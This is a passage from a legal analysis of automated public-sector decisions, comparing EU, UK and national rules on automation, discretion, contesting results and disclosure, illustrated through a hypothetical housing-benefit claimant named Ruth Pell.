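The United Kingdom applied the same prohibition and exceptions as the EU until February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced them with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. An organisation may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ruth's council therefore no longer needs an exception to automate her refusal, at least under data protection law.

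The old approach still applies to sensitive data. If a significant decision relies even partly on information about someone's health, for example, the organisation needs either that person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. This could matter more for a Discretionary Housing Payment than for housing benefit. Applicants often explain that illness has caused their money problems, and a council that fed this information into an automated system would have to meet the stricter rule. Leaving the information out would avoid that rule, but the decision would then ignore what may be the best reason to pay.

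As well as complying with data protection law, a British authority needs the legal power to decide by computer. In 2017 a tax tribunal cancelled a company's penalty for filing late because the statute required an officer to impose it, and the tax authority had not shown that an officer had. Parliament changed the law retrospectively in 2020 to let the authority use computers for such tasks. For many national benefits, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 had already allowed a computer to make decisions if an officer was responsible for its operation. That section refers to decisions by the Secretary of State, so Ruth's council would have to find its power elsewhere.

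The next table compares how these laws treat a decision without an official. It leaves out the extra rules for sensitive data.

| Law | Bound decision | Discretionary decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed if a law authorises it and provides safeguards | The same |
| Germany, section 35a | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Not allowed |
| Finland, chapter 8b | Allowed if nothing needs individual consideration and internal review is available | The same, which will exclude many more cases |
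| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Not allowed with AI | Not allowed with AI |
| Canada, federal directive | Allowed at levels I and II | The same, but discretion raises the score |
| UK, 2025 Act | Allowed with safeguards | The same, subject to the rule against fettering discretion |

National and EU rules can apply together. Germany and Finland have both authorised automated decisions, as Article 22(2) allows, and they set stricter conditions about discretion than the article requires.

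### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text begins by allowing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to be "based solely on automated processing", but only where one of the three existing conditions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes a departure from a general ban.

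A rule that forbids automation unless one of three conditions applies permits the same decisions as a rule that allows it only where one of them applies. The wording would matter in doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. A government arguing that a vague old benefit statute authorised automation would have a slightly easier case under the Commission's wording. The person affected would also lose an express right, which is easier to invoke than a limit on what organisations may do.

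One part of the Commission's proposal would clearly change the result, by letting a company rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. At present, an organisation that relies on this exception has to show that automation is necessary, and regulators have taken this to exclude cases where a less intrusive method would work. Under the proposal, a bank that could afford to have staff assess its loans could automate the assessments anyway. Although this matters a great deal to borrowers, it would hardly affect benefit claimants, because benefit authorities rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

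The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, has been more cautious. Its first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, brings back an amendment in a different form, which restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It keeps the Commission's explanation that the contract exception can apply even where a human could decide, and its condition that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

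Eleven days earlier, the presidency had sent governments a note, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listing 17 ways in which the compromise would simplify the GDPR. Article 22 is not on the list. The note also argues that simplification should not lead to substantive revisions of the GDPR's core principles. The presidency apparently did not see its new wording as one of the main changes.

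Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). If the agreed text follows the June draft on Article 22, the governments want to keep the right and loosen mainly the contract exception. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the German objections it reports concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

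*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament still had no position on 25 October. Rudl expected one in February, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says it largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. In March the heads of government had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. In December, though, the original Article 22 was still the law, so an authority planning a new system had to follow it.

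### The case for a human decision

Germany excludes discretionary decisions from section 35a, but the text does not explain why. The Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé offers a theory he calls a "reservation of humanity". He argues that the law should reserve certain decisions for people, even if software may help them.

1. When the law gives an authority discretion, the authority must weigh the circumstances of each case with proper care. This is part of a person's right to good administration.
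2. Proper weighing takes human abilities, above all the empathy to see a situation from the other person's position and the judgment to recognise that an unexpected fact is relevant.
3. Software lacks these abilities.

Software alone therefore cannot exercise discretion properly. In Spain, a Catalan act of 2010 already reflects part of this idea. It allows automated decisions only where the authority can program them using objective criteria and parameters.

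The first premise is sound for a power like the Discretionary Housing Payment, which exists because the ordinary benefit rules do not fit some people. It is weaker for discretion that an authority exercises over large groups. For example, if a city is allowed to choose between two dates for collecting a parking charge, few residents need an individual assessment of which date suits them.

Empathy, which is part of the second premise, can make decisions less fair as well as more fair. The old Dutch grants officers knew their students personally, and as a result one girl received less because she could sew. An official who finds it easy to imagine Ruth's position might find it harder with an applicant from another country. The ability to notice an unexpected fact is less open to this objection. An official who felt nothing for Ruth would still serve her well by noticing that "my sister's savings"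 might change the calculation.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the software. The program that compares a total with a limit cannot process a sentence about a sister. A language model can read the sentence, point out that ownership matters and draft a question to Ruth. It might do so more reliably than an official who has 36 seconds per file. Anyone who justifies the reservation only by what machines cannot do will have to revise it whenever machines improve, and might have to give it up for some tasks.

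A different version of the argument avoids this. People may be owed a decision from someone who can explain it, take responsibility for it and face consequences for treating them badly, however good the alternative is. Many people would object if a machine decided whether they could keep their children, even if they knew it made fewer mistakes than judges. Yet this version supports a broader conclusion than Ponce Solé needs, because a claimant might make the same argument about a bound decision. Losing housing benefit because of a simple calculation is no less serious than being refused a discretionary payment.

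A practical objection to a reservation of humanity is that requiring a human to decide does not ensure that the human thinks about the case, as the Polish job centres showed. The rule protects people only if officials have enough time and information to consider each case, but the authority probably bought the software hoping to need less of both.

### Discretion exercised in advance

Another reply to Ponce Solé is that automated decisions still involve human judgment, because people exercise it when they design the system. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took this view in ruling 2270/2019. In that case, software had matched thousands of school teachers to posts in a national recruitment. Some complained that it had sent them far from home without regard to their listed preferences, although suitable posts were free.

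The court did not object to software, and saw clear advantages in automating large numbers of standard applications where the data are certain and there is nothing to appraise. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people make and a machine only applies. It therefore concluded that the rule must be reasonable and proportionate, and open enough for a judge and the people it affects to understand. An authority also cannot hand its discretion to the software, so it must exercise that discretion when it develops the system, and must keep testing and updating it.

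The teachers won on transparency grounds, because nobody could establish how the software had assigned the posts. Assigning posts by rank and preference is close to a bound decision, so the court did not have to decide how far an authority can automate a real choice. In December 2019, the court went further in ruling 8472/2019 and saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. It added that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated result.

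Suppose Ruth's council exercises its discretion in advance by automating its Discretionary Housing Payments with a formula. An applicant gets 2 points for each week of rent arrears and 10 for a serious health condition, and the council pays anyone with at least 20 points. Ruth is six weeks behind and has a heart condition, so she gets 12 + 10 = 22 points and a payment. Her neighbour is nine weeks behind and in good health, so he gets 18 points and no payment, although he has just taken in two grandchildren whose mother has died.

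The team that wrote the formula chose to give 2 points for each week instead of 3. With 3, he would have had 27 points and been paid. This choice was an exercise of discretion, and arguably a better one than relying on an official's mood on the day, because the council can publish the weights and apply them to everyone. But the team never thought about the grandchildren, and leaving them out had the same effect as deciding that they didn't matter.

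The Council of State tried to deal with this by requiring the software to contain a definite solution for even the most improbable case. No team could meet that standard for payments meant to help people in unusual trouble. The more a power is meant for situations nobody can list, the less an authority can decide in advance how to use it. This seems a better guide to what can be automated than a decision's legal label, and it explains why the Finnish test is whether a case has circumstances that need individual consideration.

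Ferrari Zumbini considers that moving discretion into algorithmic design raises questions of legitimacy, accountability and democratic control. An official's choice about Ruth affects one person, who will hear about it. The number of points per week affects every applicant for years, and a contractor might choose it without the councillors ever seeing it. The point about design shows that people still exercise judgment, but it does not refute Ponce Solé, because that judgment concerns groups of applicants and he wants someone to consider the individual.

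### The English rule against fettering discretion

English courts have dealt with the conflict between general rules and individual cases for about a century, mostly in cases that did not involve computers. An authority with discretion may adopt a policy on how to use it, but acts unlawfully if it applies the policy so rigidly that it will not consider whether a case deserves an exception. Lawyers call this "fettering" discretion.

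The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A ministry had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the ministry's refusal to give the company a grant for them. It held that an authority that handles many applications may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided that it is willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry had listened to the company and still decided to apply its limit.

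A programmer could write the £25 limit in one line of code, but whether the result was lawful would depend on how the system treated a company with a good reason for an exception. If the software refused every item below the limit and nobody read the company's letter, the ministry would have failed to consider the company's case. Fully automating a discretionary power is therefore very hard to reconcile with the English rule, even though the 2025 data protection Act permits it.

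Councils have lost in court over Discretionary Housing Payments even without automation. In 2015 the High Court ruled against Sandwell, a council near Birmingham, for always counting one part of a disability benefit as income when it assessed these payments. That part was meant to cover the cost of care, so people could not spend it on rent. An automated system would have applied the same practice to every applicant.

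The council could probably use the points formula lawfully at step 4 of the five-step scale. The software would pay everyone with 20 points or more, and an official would review anyone below 20 who had filled in a box for other circumstances. The neighbour would mention his grandchildren there, and the official would be free to pay him. This resembles the German tax rule on free-text fields, but the legal tests differ. English judges would consider whether the council was still willing to make exceptions, whereas the test in the German tax code is whether there is a reason to involve an official.

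It is harder to say whether the council could refuse the neighbour automatically and consider the grandchildren only if he asked for a review. The council could argue that it remained willing to listen, but it would have made the first decision without being able to consider his circumstances, and people struggling to pay their rent may not ask for a review. Asking about his circumstances before refusing him would be safer.

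The rule would not help Ruth with her housing benefit, because the council has no discretion to fetter in awarding it. If the council trained a model on ten years of its officials' awards of discretionary payments, the model might follow a consistent pattern that nobody had adopted as a policy or could state in words. An applicant who wanted an exception would first have to find out what that pattern was.

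## What the right to object consists of

A council that lets software refuse a claim may offer the applicant several ways to respond. These come from different branches of law, and some give the applicant much less than their names suggest.

| Entitlement | Who must act | What can change | The decision meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being heard beforehand | The authority asks, the person replies | The facts behind the decision | Does not exist yet |
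| Refusing automated treatment | The person refuses, the authority finds an official | Who decides | If the refusal comes in time, the case waits for an official |
| Human intervention | The person asks, an official takes up the case | The result, if the official sees a reason to change it | Usually stands |
| Stating one's view | The person writes, the authority takes note | Possibly nothing | Usually stands |
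| Contesting the result | The person gives reasons, the authority deals with them | The result | Usually stands |
| Internal review | The person applies, the authority decides again | The facts, the law and any discretionary choice | Suspended in some countries |
| Appeal to a court or tribunal | The person appeals, a judge decides | The whole decision, or only its lawfulness | Suspended in some countries |

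A hearing would be the least burdensome remedy for Ruth Pell, because it could prevent the refusal altogether. If she opted out of automated treatment, an official would decide her claim but might not ask her anything. An official who looked only at the bank entry would refuse her claim, just as the software did.

Human intervention has the same weakness. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) points out that a qualified person could check that the system had worked correctly and confirm its result without any real dialogue with the person affected. In Ruth's case, the system worked as its programmers intended. If she also stated her view, the file would contain a note about her sister, but the official might not act on it. If she contested the refusal, the council would arguably have to decide whose money it was and tell her why.

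An internal review would give Ruth a fresh decision. *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) applies several countries' laws to an imaginary restaurant owner who was refused a bonus. According to its German part, the authority in some German states uses the internal review to reconsider whether its decision was sensible as well as lawful. On appeal, Austrian administrative courts must make their own findings of fact, and *Austria* (Zußner, 2026) concludes that they cannot simply rely on the result of an earlier algorithmic decision. A judge with the same duty in Ruth's case could find that the money was her sister's.

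### What happens to the decision in the meantime

Ruth could win her challenge after the council has collected the £600. Suspensive effect prevents this by barring an authority from enforcing a decision until the challenge to it is over. Complaints to the Austrian administrative courts generally have this effect. *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (Rajal, Klein and Üblagger, 2025) explains that it stops a possibly unlawful decision from having consequences that are difficult to reverse. German law has a similar general rule for internal review, with exceptions for taxes and other public charges. Dutch law has the opposite general rule, so a person who objects to a decision must usually ask a court separately to suspend it. English law has no general rule that a challenge suspends a decision, so Ruth would be wise to ask the council to wait.

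Suspension would help her with the debt but not with her rent, because suspending the refusal would only return her to having a claim that nobody had granted. For the rent, she would need a provisional payment.

Her position would be different if she had received £90 a week for years and the software had then stopped the payments. Suspending that decision would restart them, and she would receive £1,800 during a 20-week review. If she lost, the council might ask for the money back. Suspensive effect therefore gives more protection to people who already receive a benefit than to people applying for one, although both may be unable to pay their rent.

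### Article 21, Article 22(3) and ordinary appeal

Article 21 of the GDPR contains a right called the right to object, but it would do little for Ruth. It lets a person object, for reasons connected with their own situation, when an organisation uses their personal data for a public task or for its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. Only an objection to direct marketing obliges it to stop in every case. The right does not apply if the organisation relies on consent, a contract or a legal obligation to use the data.

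According to Sarra, the Article 21 right concerns the processing, while the right to contest concerns its outcome. If Ruth's council matches bank data because a law obliges it to, she has no Article 21 right. If the council relies on its public task instead, she could argue that the matching gives misleading results for someone who looks after a relative's money. The council would probably reply that it cannot check claims without the matching. Even if she won, the council would have to stop using the data but not award her any benefit.

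Article 18 restricts most uses of the data while the organisation considers an Article 21 objection. This is the closest the GDPR comes to suspending a decision while it is challenged, but the refusal itself remains in effect.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires safeguards for automated decisions that rest on a contract or on consent. These include at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a chance to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, as it usually must for a public authority, Article 22(2) requires only that the law contain "suitable measures". On a literal reading, the three safeguards therefore do not cover most automated decisions by public authorities.

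The EU's data protection regulators treat the three safeguards as a minimum for decisions authorised by law too, although the GDPR does not say so. Sarra thinks the drafters left them out because a state already has courts and procedures for challenging its decisions, so a second set would have been superfluous. On this view, the legislature should, if anything, provide stronger protection. Bayamlıoğlu (2021), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, however, expects people to end up with different standards of protection against public and private decisions, and notes that some member states have used the exception almost as a blanket permission for public bodies to automate.

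Sarra's explanation is convincing where a claimant can easily get a full review of the facts, but much less so where the only remedy is a court that examines lawfulness. The question no longer arises in the United Kingdom, because the 2025 Act requires the safeguards for every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, whatever its legal basis. Ruth therefore has clearer protection in the text of the law than a claimant in Vienna or Lyon would.

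An ordinary administrative appeal doesn't depend on how much of the decision was automated. Ferrari Zumbini found no legal system in her comparison that exempts automated decisions from judicial review.

Ruth would, however, need a decision to appeal against. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* describes a case from Amsterdam in which an online form rejected an application for COVID support. When the applicant objected, the authority replied that the response on the screen was not a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam disagreed and held that the applicant could object to it and appeal. The authority's view would have prevented both internal review and an appeal to the courts. If her council's online form displayed "you are not eligible" and did not let her continue, Ruth should ask for a written decision.

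### Whether "contest" adds anything to "human intervention"

The GDPR defines none of the three safeguards in Article 22(3), and scholars disagree about whether the right to contest has any content of its own. Sarra explains why it might not, using the case of an organisation that has followed the GDPR throughout. The organisation had a legal ground for automating the decision, so the person cannot complain about automation as such. It also told the person about the system, and the person could have corrected the data earlier. Contesting the result might then mean only asking someone to look at it again, which is the same as the right to human intervention, or saying that the result is wrong, which is the same as the right to state one's view.

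Some writers do treat human intervention as central. Marco Almada, whom Lyons and colleagues quote, argues that a contestable system must "at a bare minimum" let people effectively seek human intervention. Bayamlıoğlu instead calls the right to contest the "core remedy" and criticises the habit of treating the three safeguards as alternatives of equal rank. In his view, the purpose of human intervention is to let people express their views and contest the decision effectively. On this reading, an official who confirmed Ruth's refusal without considering her argument would not have given her what the article requires.

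Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, reach a similar position from American law. Proposals in the United States mostly concerned regulating whole systems, through measures such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski and Urban also want an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. One existing scheme they study lets cardholders make a credit card company investigate a charge by disputing it in writing within 60 days. The company must then correct the bill or explain why it thinks the charge is right, and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. This right includes a deadline, a duty to answer and a form of suspensive effect, none of which Article 22(3) mentions.

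Sarra makes the most ambitious claim, that the right to contest is the highest level of safeguard and includes the lower ones. Sarra first argues that the drafters would hardly have listed three rights if they meant only two, and then draws on Roman law, where *litis contestatio* was the moment when the parties fixed the terms of their dispute before witnesses so that a judge could decide it. Sarra concludes that a right to contest requires a procedure in which the person can present arguments and evidence and receive a decision from someone who does not simply take the organisation's side.

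Sarra identifies a puzzle that also complicates this reading. If a person asks for human intervention and a competent official reviews the automated refusal, the result is arguably no longer based solely on automated processing. Article 22 would then stop applying, and the person would lose the right to contest the result. An organisation could exploit this by employing a qualified person to confirm every result. But if the person contests the decision without asking for human intervention, the organisation might use software to handle the dispute. That would produce another automated decision, which the person could also contest, and the series would end only when they asked for human intervention.

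Sarra's solution is to distinguish between confirming a decision and changing it. If the official changes the result, that is a new human decision and the special rights end. If the official confirms it, the outcome is still the machine's, and the person can still contest it. This would stop the abuse, but the distinction is not quite right, because an official who considers Ruth's explanation and still refuses her has also made a real human decision.

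The safeguards apply because software alone made the original decision, and an official's later involvement doesn't change that. Ruth could therefore ask for human intervention first and still contest the refusal afterwards.

An organisation is also unlikely to be able to provide everything Sarra asks for. A council that reviews its own refusal can listen to Ruth and examine her sister's bank statements, but it has an interest in the result, which is why the European Court of Human Rights objected to the old housing benefit review boards. Sarra's more modest claim, that the organisation must deal with the person's reasons, is easier to defend and would be enough to distinguish contesting a decision from obtaining human intervention.

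The dispute makes little practical difference to Ruth as long as the council takes its reconsiderations seriously, because she can already present evidence at that stage and then appeal. It matters more when a bank's software refuses someone a loan. No tribunal will decide whether the bank should lend the money, so the right to contest may be that person's only chance to make the bank respond to an argument.

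### Objecting to the system behind the decision

Ruth can argue that the money in this account belongs to her sister, or that the council should not treat every account in an applicant's name as the applicant's own. The first complaint, if it succeeds, corrects her claim. The second could also help other tenants.

Ferrari Zumbini sees a "right to algorithmic appeal" emerging, which would let a person challenge both the decision and the algorithm that produced it. She compares it to the established practice of challenging a general administrative measure together with the individual decision that applies it. The comparison fits Italy well because its Council of State already treats an algorithm as an administrative rule. A court could then set aside an unreasonable algorithm on the same grounds as an unreasonable regulation.

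She lists five conditions for such an appeal to be effective. The person must know that an algorithm was involved, and must be able to get enough information to challenge it. Judges need technical knowledge or expert help. Procedural rules must accommodate technical evidence while protecting trade secrets. Suitable remedies must be available.

The remedies would be the hardest part for Ruth. Her other difficulties are modest, because a judge can understand a rule that counts every account in her name without knowing computer science. But the First-tier Tribunal, which decides her appeal, cannot order the council to rewrite its program, so the council could pay Ruth and refuse the next tenant in the same way. To challenge the rule itself, she would probably need judicial review, in which a court could declare the practice unlawful.

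In some systems, it is hard to correct one person's result without affecting other people's. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's statistical system to measure teachers' effect on their pupils' progress, and ended some teachers' contracts because of their scores. Lyons and colleagues report that twelve teachers and their union argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the scores, because the company treated its code and method as trade secrets. In 2017 a federal court allowed their due process claim to proceed, and noted that each score depended on the others, so recalculating one teacher's score could change those of colleagues.

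People who challenge a system can also be wrong about what it does. In several Estonian cases about tree-felling permits, one objection was that artificial intelligence had made decisions that required discretion. The Tallinn Administrative Court held in 2022 that the forestry authority remained responsible for its decisions whatever tools it used. The objection failed on the facts because, as the Estonian part of *Case 1* explains, the authority had not used AI, and its electronic tools had left the staff's discretion intact.

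*On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) proposes analysing a system by the norms contained in its behaviour instead of by its mechanics. The analysis covers the data the system takes in, the norms it applies to them, the context and consequences of the decision, and the people who are accountable. This would be a good way to organise Ruth's case, and she could make the whole argument without seeing any code. The data correctly show an account in her name. The norm is that whoever is named on an account owns the money in it, which is false in her case. The consequence is that she loses her benefit, and the council is accountable.

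This is harder to apply to a learned system. If a model gave Ruth a high risk score, there might be no norm that anyone could state in a sentence. She could still object to the use of a particular kind of data, such as her age or postcode. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an authority that accepts such an objection could make a new decision without that input. A programmer can remove an input from a written rule by deleting a line, but in a learned model other data may carry much of the same information. The authority might have to retrain the model, and would still need to check whether the score had changed for the right reason.

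### Stopping the software before it decides

It may be best to object before the authority issues a refusal. Ferrari Zumbini treats the option to halt an automated procedure and ask for a human as a legal requirement in Austria. But Zußner, whose chapter she relies on, writes that no Austrian statute regulates automated administrative decisions in general, and derives the option from the constitutional right to a fair hearing. The option is only one of three ways an authority could respect that right. The authority could instead let the person make a statement before the automated procedure, for example in the application, or have the software pause for a statement and then continue automatically.

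These choices would affect Ruth very differently. She had her say in the application form, but she filled it in before the council matched her data, so she could not comment on the account the council found. Since Zußner also says that the authority must let people comment on its findings of fact, the form should not be enough in a case like hers. A pause after the match would let her mention her sister, but this could change the result only if the software could use her answer. A human decision would be safest, provided she could ask for it after learning about the match.

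Zußner adds that a later court hearing cannot make up for the lack of a hearing before the authority, which makes the Austrian position stronger than the usual advice to appeal. But it may rarely matter at present, because Austria has automated few decisions, mostly ones with clear criteria such as family allowance after a birth. In ordinary procedures, a decision is void unless an authorised person approves it. Special laws on tax, student grants and farm subsidies treat automated decisions as approved, so the option to ask for a human would be most useful there.

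Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law applies when automated decision-making significantly affects someone's rights and interests. It lets the person demand an explanation and refuse to accept a fully automated decision. In *Case 1*, Xixin Wang applies the article to the refused bonus and concludes that the restaurant owner could make the authority explain its decision. She could also ask a higher authority to reconsider the refusal, or go to court.

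Ferrari Zumbini considers these rights only theoretical so far. Her evidence is that no citizen has yet obtained information through the courts about an algorithm used by a public authority. This evidence bears more on the right to an explanation than on the right of refusal, although people will have trouble refusing an algorithm they cannot find out about.

Even with willing courts, a right of refusal would have limits. Because it covers only "completely automated" decisions, agencies could avoid it by having an official give token approval, as they can with "solely" in the GDPR. If Ruth had to refuse before the decision, she would have to guess whether the software would make a mistake, and she might give up a quick award and wait months for an official. If she could refuse afterwards, she would do so only if she had lost, and the right would be almost the same as human intervention. The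 official would not have to listen to her in either case. The right is most valuable to people who object to automation on principle, and less so to those who, like Ruth, have a fact to add.

### Objections decided by software

Finland has begun to automate decisions on objections as well. Finnish Customs made about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and software made about 98% of them. Customs generally automates a decision only if the customer gets what they asked for. Otherwise the customer can comment and an official decides. Since January 2024, software may also grant a request for internal review that presents a new claim or new evidence, but only an official may refuse the request or grant something different.

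The main exception concerns requests to cancel an import declaration before Customs has issued its clearance decision. Software may accept or reject these requests. Cases can also lapse automatically if the customer doesn't act by a deadline. No review is available for a lapsed case, so the customer has to submit a new declaration.

Customs describes internal review as the way to have a person deal with the matter, as data protection law requires. Yet it lets software handle some reviews, arguing that a customer who has won doesn't need the protection of a human decision. That is reasonable as far as the customer's own interests go. If Ruth asked for a reconsideration and software paid her in full the next morning, she probably wouldn't insist on talking to an official.

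To hear an objection, whoever decides it must at least be able to understand the reason given and change the result because of it. Finnish Customs, for example, automates some requests to cancel certain import declarations after clearance, under a special VAT scheme. The software can handle a request if it gives the number of a replacement declaration or includes a statement of reasons. As Customs describes the procedure, any statement is enough, whatever it says. The customer may therefore succeed without anyone having considered whether the reasons were good.

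A refusal by software is much harder to accept. If Ruth's council ran the same program on the same bank data, it would only be repeating the decision, whatever it called the procedure. If a language model processed the reason in her letter and could change the result because of it, she would have been heard in that limited sense.

Sarra would still object, doubting that an organisation can use statistical estimates to properly answer a defence that is specific to one person's situation. This is a strong argument against using a risk score to decide an objection, but a weaker one against a system that examines the particular documents Ruth sends. If that system rejected her evidence, though, she would still need somebody with the authority to disagree with it, and under Sarra's literal reading of the GDPR she might have to ask for that person separately. In Austria, according to Zußner, the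 prevailing view is that a human judge must decide any case that reaches the courts. A claimant there could eventually get a decision from a person, but perhaps only after months without benefits.

The Finnish rule for reviews avoids most of this, because only an official can decide a review against someone. But officials could still miss a fault in the system. Suppose Ruth's council automatically paid everyone who wrote in to say that an account belonged to a relative. Each of them would be satisfied, and officials might not notice that the rule about accounts was wrong. Tenants who had not written in would continue to lose their benefit because of it.

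## What a person must be told in order to object

A tenant can write to the council about a relative's savings only if she knows that the council counted them. If Ruth Pell's refusal letter gives only the result, she has to guess what the problem was. To object effectively, she needs to know that the council used software, what part it played in the result, and which facts and weights counted. She also needs some way to show that one of those facts or weights is wrong.

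### What goes wrong when information is missing

If Ruth doesn't know that software compared her form with bank data, she will probably assume that an official read the form and didn't believe it. She might write back to say that she is honest and cannot pay her rent, but that wouldn't change a bound decision. She also has no reason to ask for human intervention, because as far as she knows a human has already decided.

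A letter can mention software without explaining what it did. "We use automated tools to process claims" is true at all five steps of the scale, so Ruth cannot tell from it whether an official has read her explanation. This matters because repeating the explanation to a person may be enough if nobody has read it, but she needs better evidence if an official has already rejected it.

For a bound decision, the most useful information is usually the disputed fact. If Ruth is told only that her savings are over the limit, and not which savings were counted, she might check her own statements several times without thinking of an account she has never regarded as hers.

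Knowing the weights matters more when a formula replaces an official's discretion. Ruth's neighbour missed a Discretionary Housing Payment by two points, and each week of rent arrears was worth two points. Suppose he was ten weeks behind but the council had recorded nine. He would hardly bother to dispute one week unless he knew how much it counted. A full list of the factors would also show him that the formula left out the grandchildren he had taken in.

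Someone can have all this information and still be unable to prove a mistake. The Houston teachers, for example, knew their scores but could not check the calculation. Ruth has a better chance of proving a mistake, because her sister's bank statements would show who paid the money in.

Not every objection needs all of this information. Ruth could win her claim knowing only the account and the balance. But she would need to know about the software to realise that the same rule affects other tenants, or to argue that a risk score had unfairly singled her out for data matching. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski making a similar point. She says that people with a right to correction need to see errors, while people with a right against discrimination need to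 see which factors counted.

### Which decisions trigger a duty to inform

The oldest duty is to give reasons for an unfavourable decision. In principle it is the same whether an official or a program decides, but in practice it can be weaker for automated decisions. Section 39 of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority omit reasons when it issues a decision using automatic equipment and the circumstances do not call for them. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although Ruth can ask for them in writing.

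Newer duties apply only if software contributed to the decision in a particular way.

| Legal duty | Decisions that trigger it | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty to give reasons | Usually any unfavourable decision | The facts and the legal grounds |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | That the decision was automated, and the logic involved |
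| UK, 2025 Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision |
| France, article L. 311-3-1 | Decisions based on an algorithm, with or without an official | That an algorithm contributed and, on request, how |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, with or without an official | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

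The GDPR and British duties create a problem for hybrid decisions. If the council maintains that an official decided Ruth's claim, it will not think it owes her an explanation of the software. But she may need that explanation to show that the official only clicked "approve". A duty that also applies to hybrid decisions avoids this problem.

Ruth can also use the ordinary right of access in Article 15, which lets anyone ask for a copy of their personal data however the authority made its decision. The copy should include the bank entry, though not necessarily what the council did with it. But it could arrive after her one-month deadline to ask for a reconsideration, because an organisation has a month to answer an access request and can take two more if the request is complex.

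### The French disclosure duty

France has the broadest of these duties. A 2016 law added article L. 311-3-1 to its code on relations between the public and the administration, requiring any individual decision based on algorithmic processing to carry an explicit notice of that fact. The notice must give the purpose of the processing and inform the person of their right to obtain the rules behind it and its main characteristics. It must also explain how to request this information and how to complain to the national commission on access to documents if the authority refuses.

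If the person asks, the authority must disclose, in an intelligible form:

- how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision
- the data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to that person's situation
- the operations that the processing carried out

The first item would be pointless if the algorithm always decided alone, which shows that the duty extends to hybrid decisions. The third is the most valuable to someone like the neighbour. To satisfy it, an authority has to apply the weights to his nine weeks of arrears, and a general description of the formula is not enough.

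Since July 2020, Article 47 of the French data protection act has made any fully automated decision void if it lacks the notice. If an official took part, the notice is still required, but leaving it out does not automatically void the decision. A court would have to decide under its general rules whether the omission matters. An authority therefore has some reason to add an official's signature, as it does under the GDPR. The automatic penalty also applies only to a missing notice, not to a poor answer to someone who asks for details.

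If Ruth lived in France and software alone had refused her claim without the notice, the refusal would be void, and so would a demand for the £600 based on it. But the authority could make the same decision again with the notice attached. She would have gained some time and learned that software was involved, but she would still need to explain about her sister.

The duty does not apply where disclosure would harm interests such as public security or the detection of offences. A benefits agency might rely on this exception to avoid describing how it selects claims for fraud checks. It could also argue that a score which only triggers a check is not the basis of the later refusal. Special rules apply to the algorithms French universities use to rank applicants. Applicants can ask for the criteria and the reasons for the decision on their own application, but not for the details of the ranking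 algorithm. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted this on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used an algorithm.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant explaining the person's own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to BEUC, when she asked the agency to explain the result, it resisted, citing trade secrets among other defences. The information it did supply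 suggested she was creditworthy, which made the phone company's refusal harder to understand.

The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

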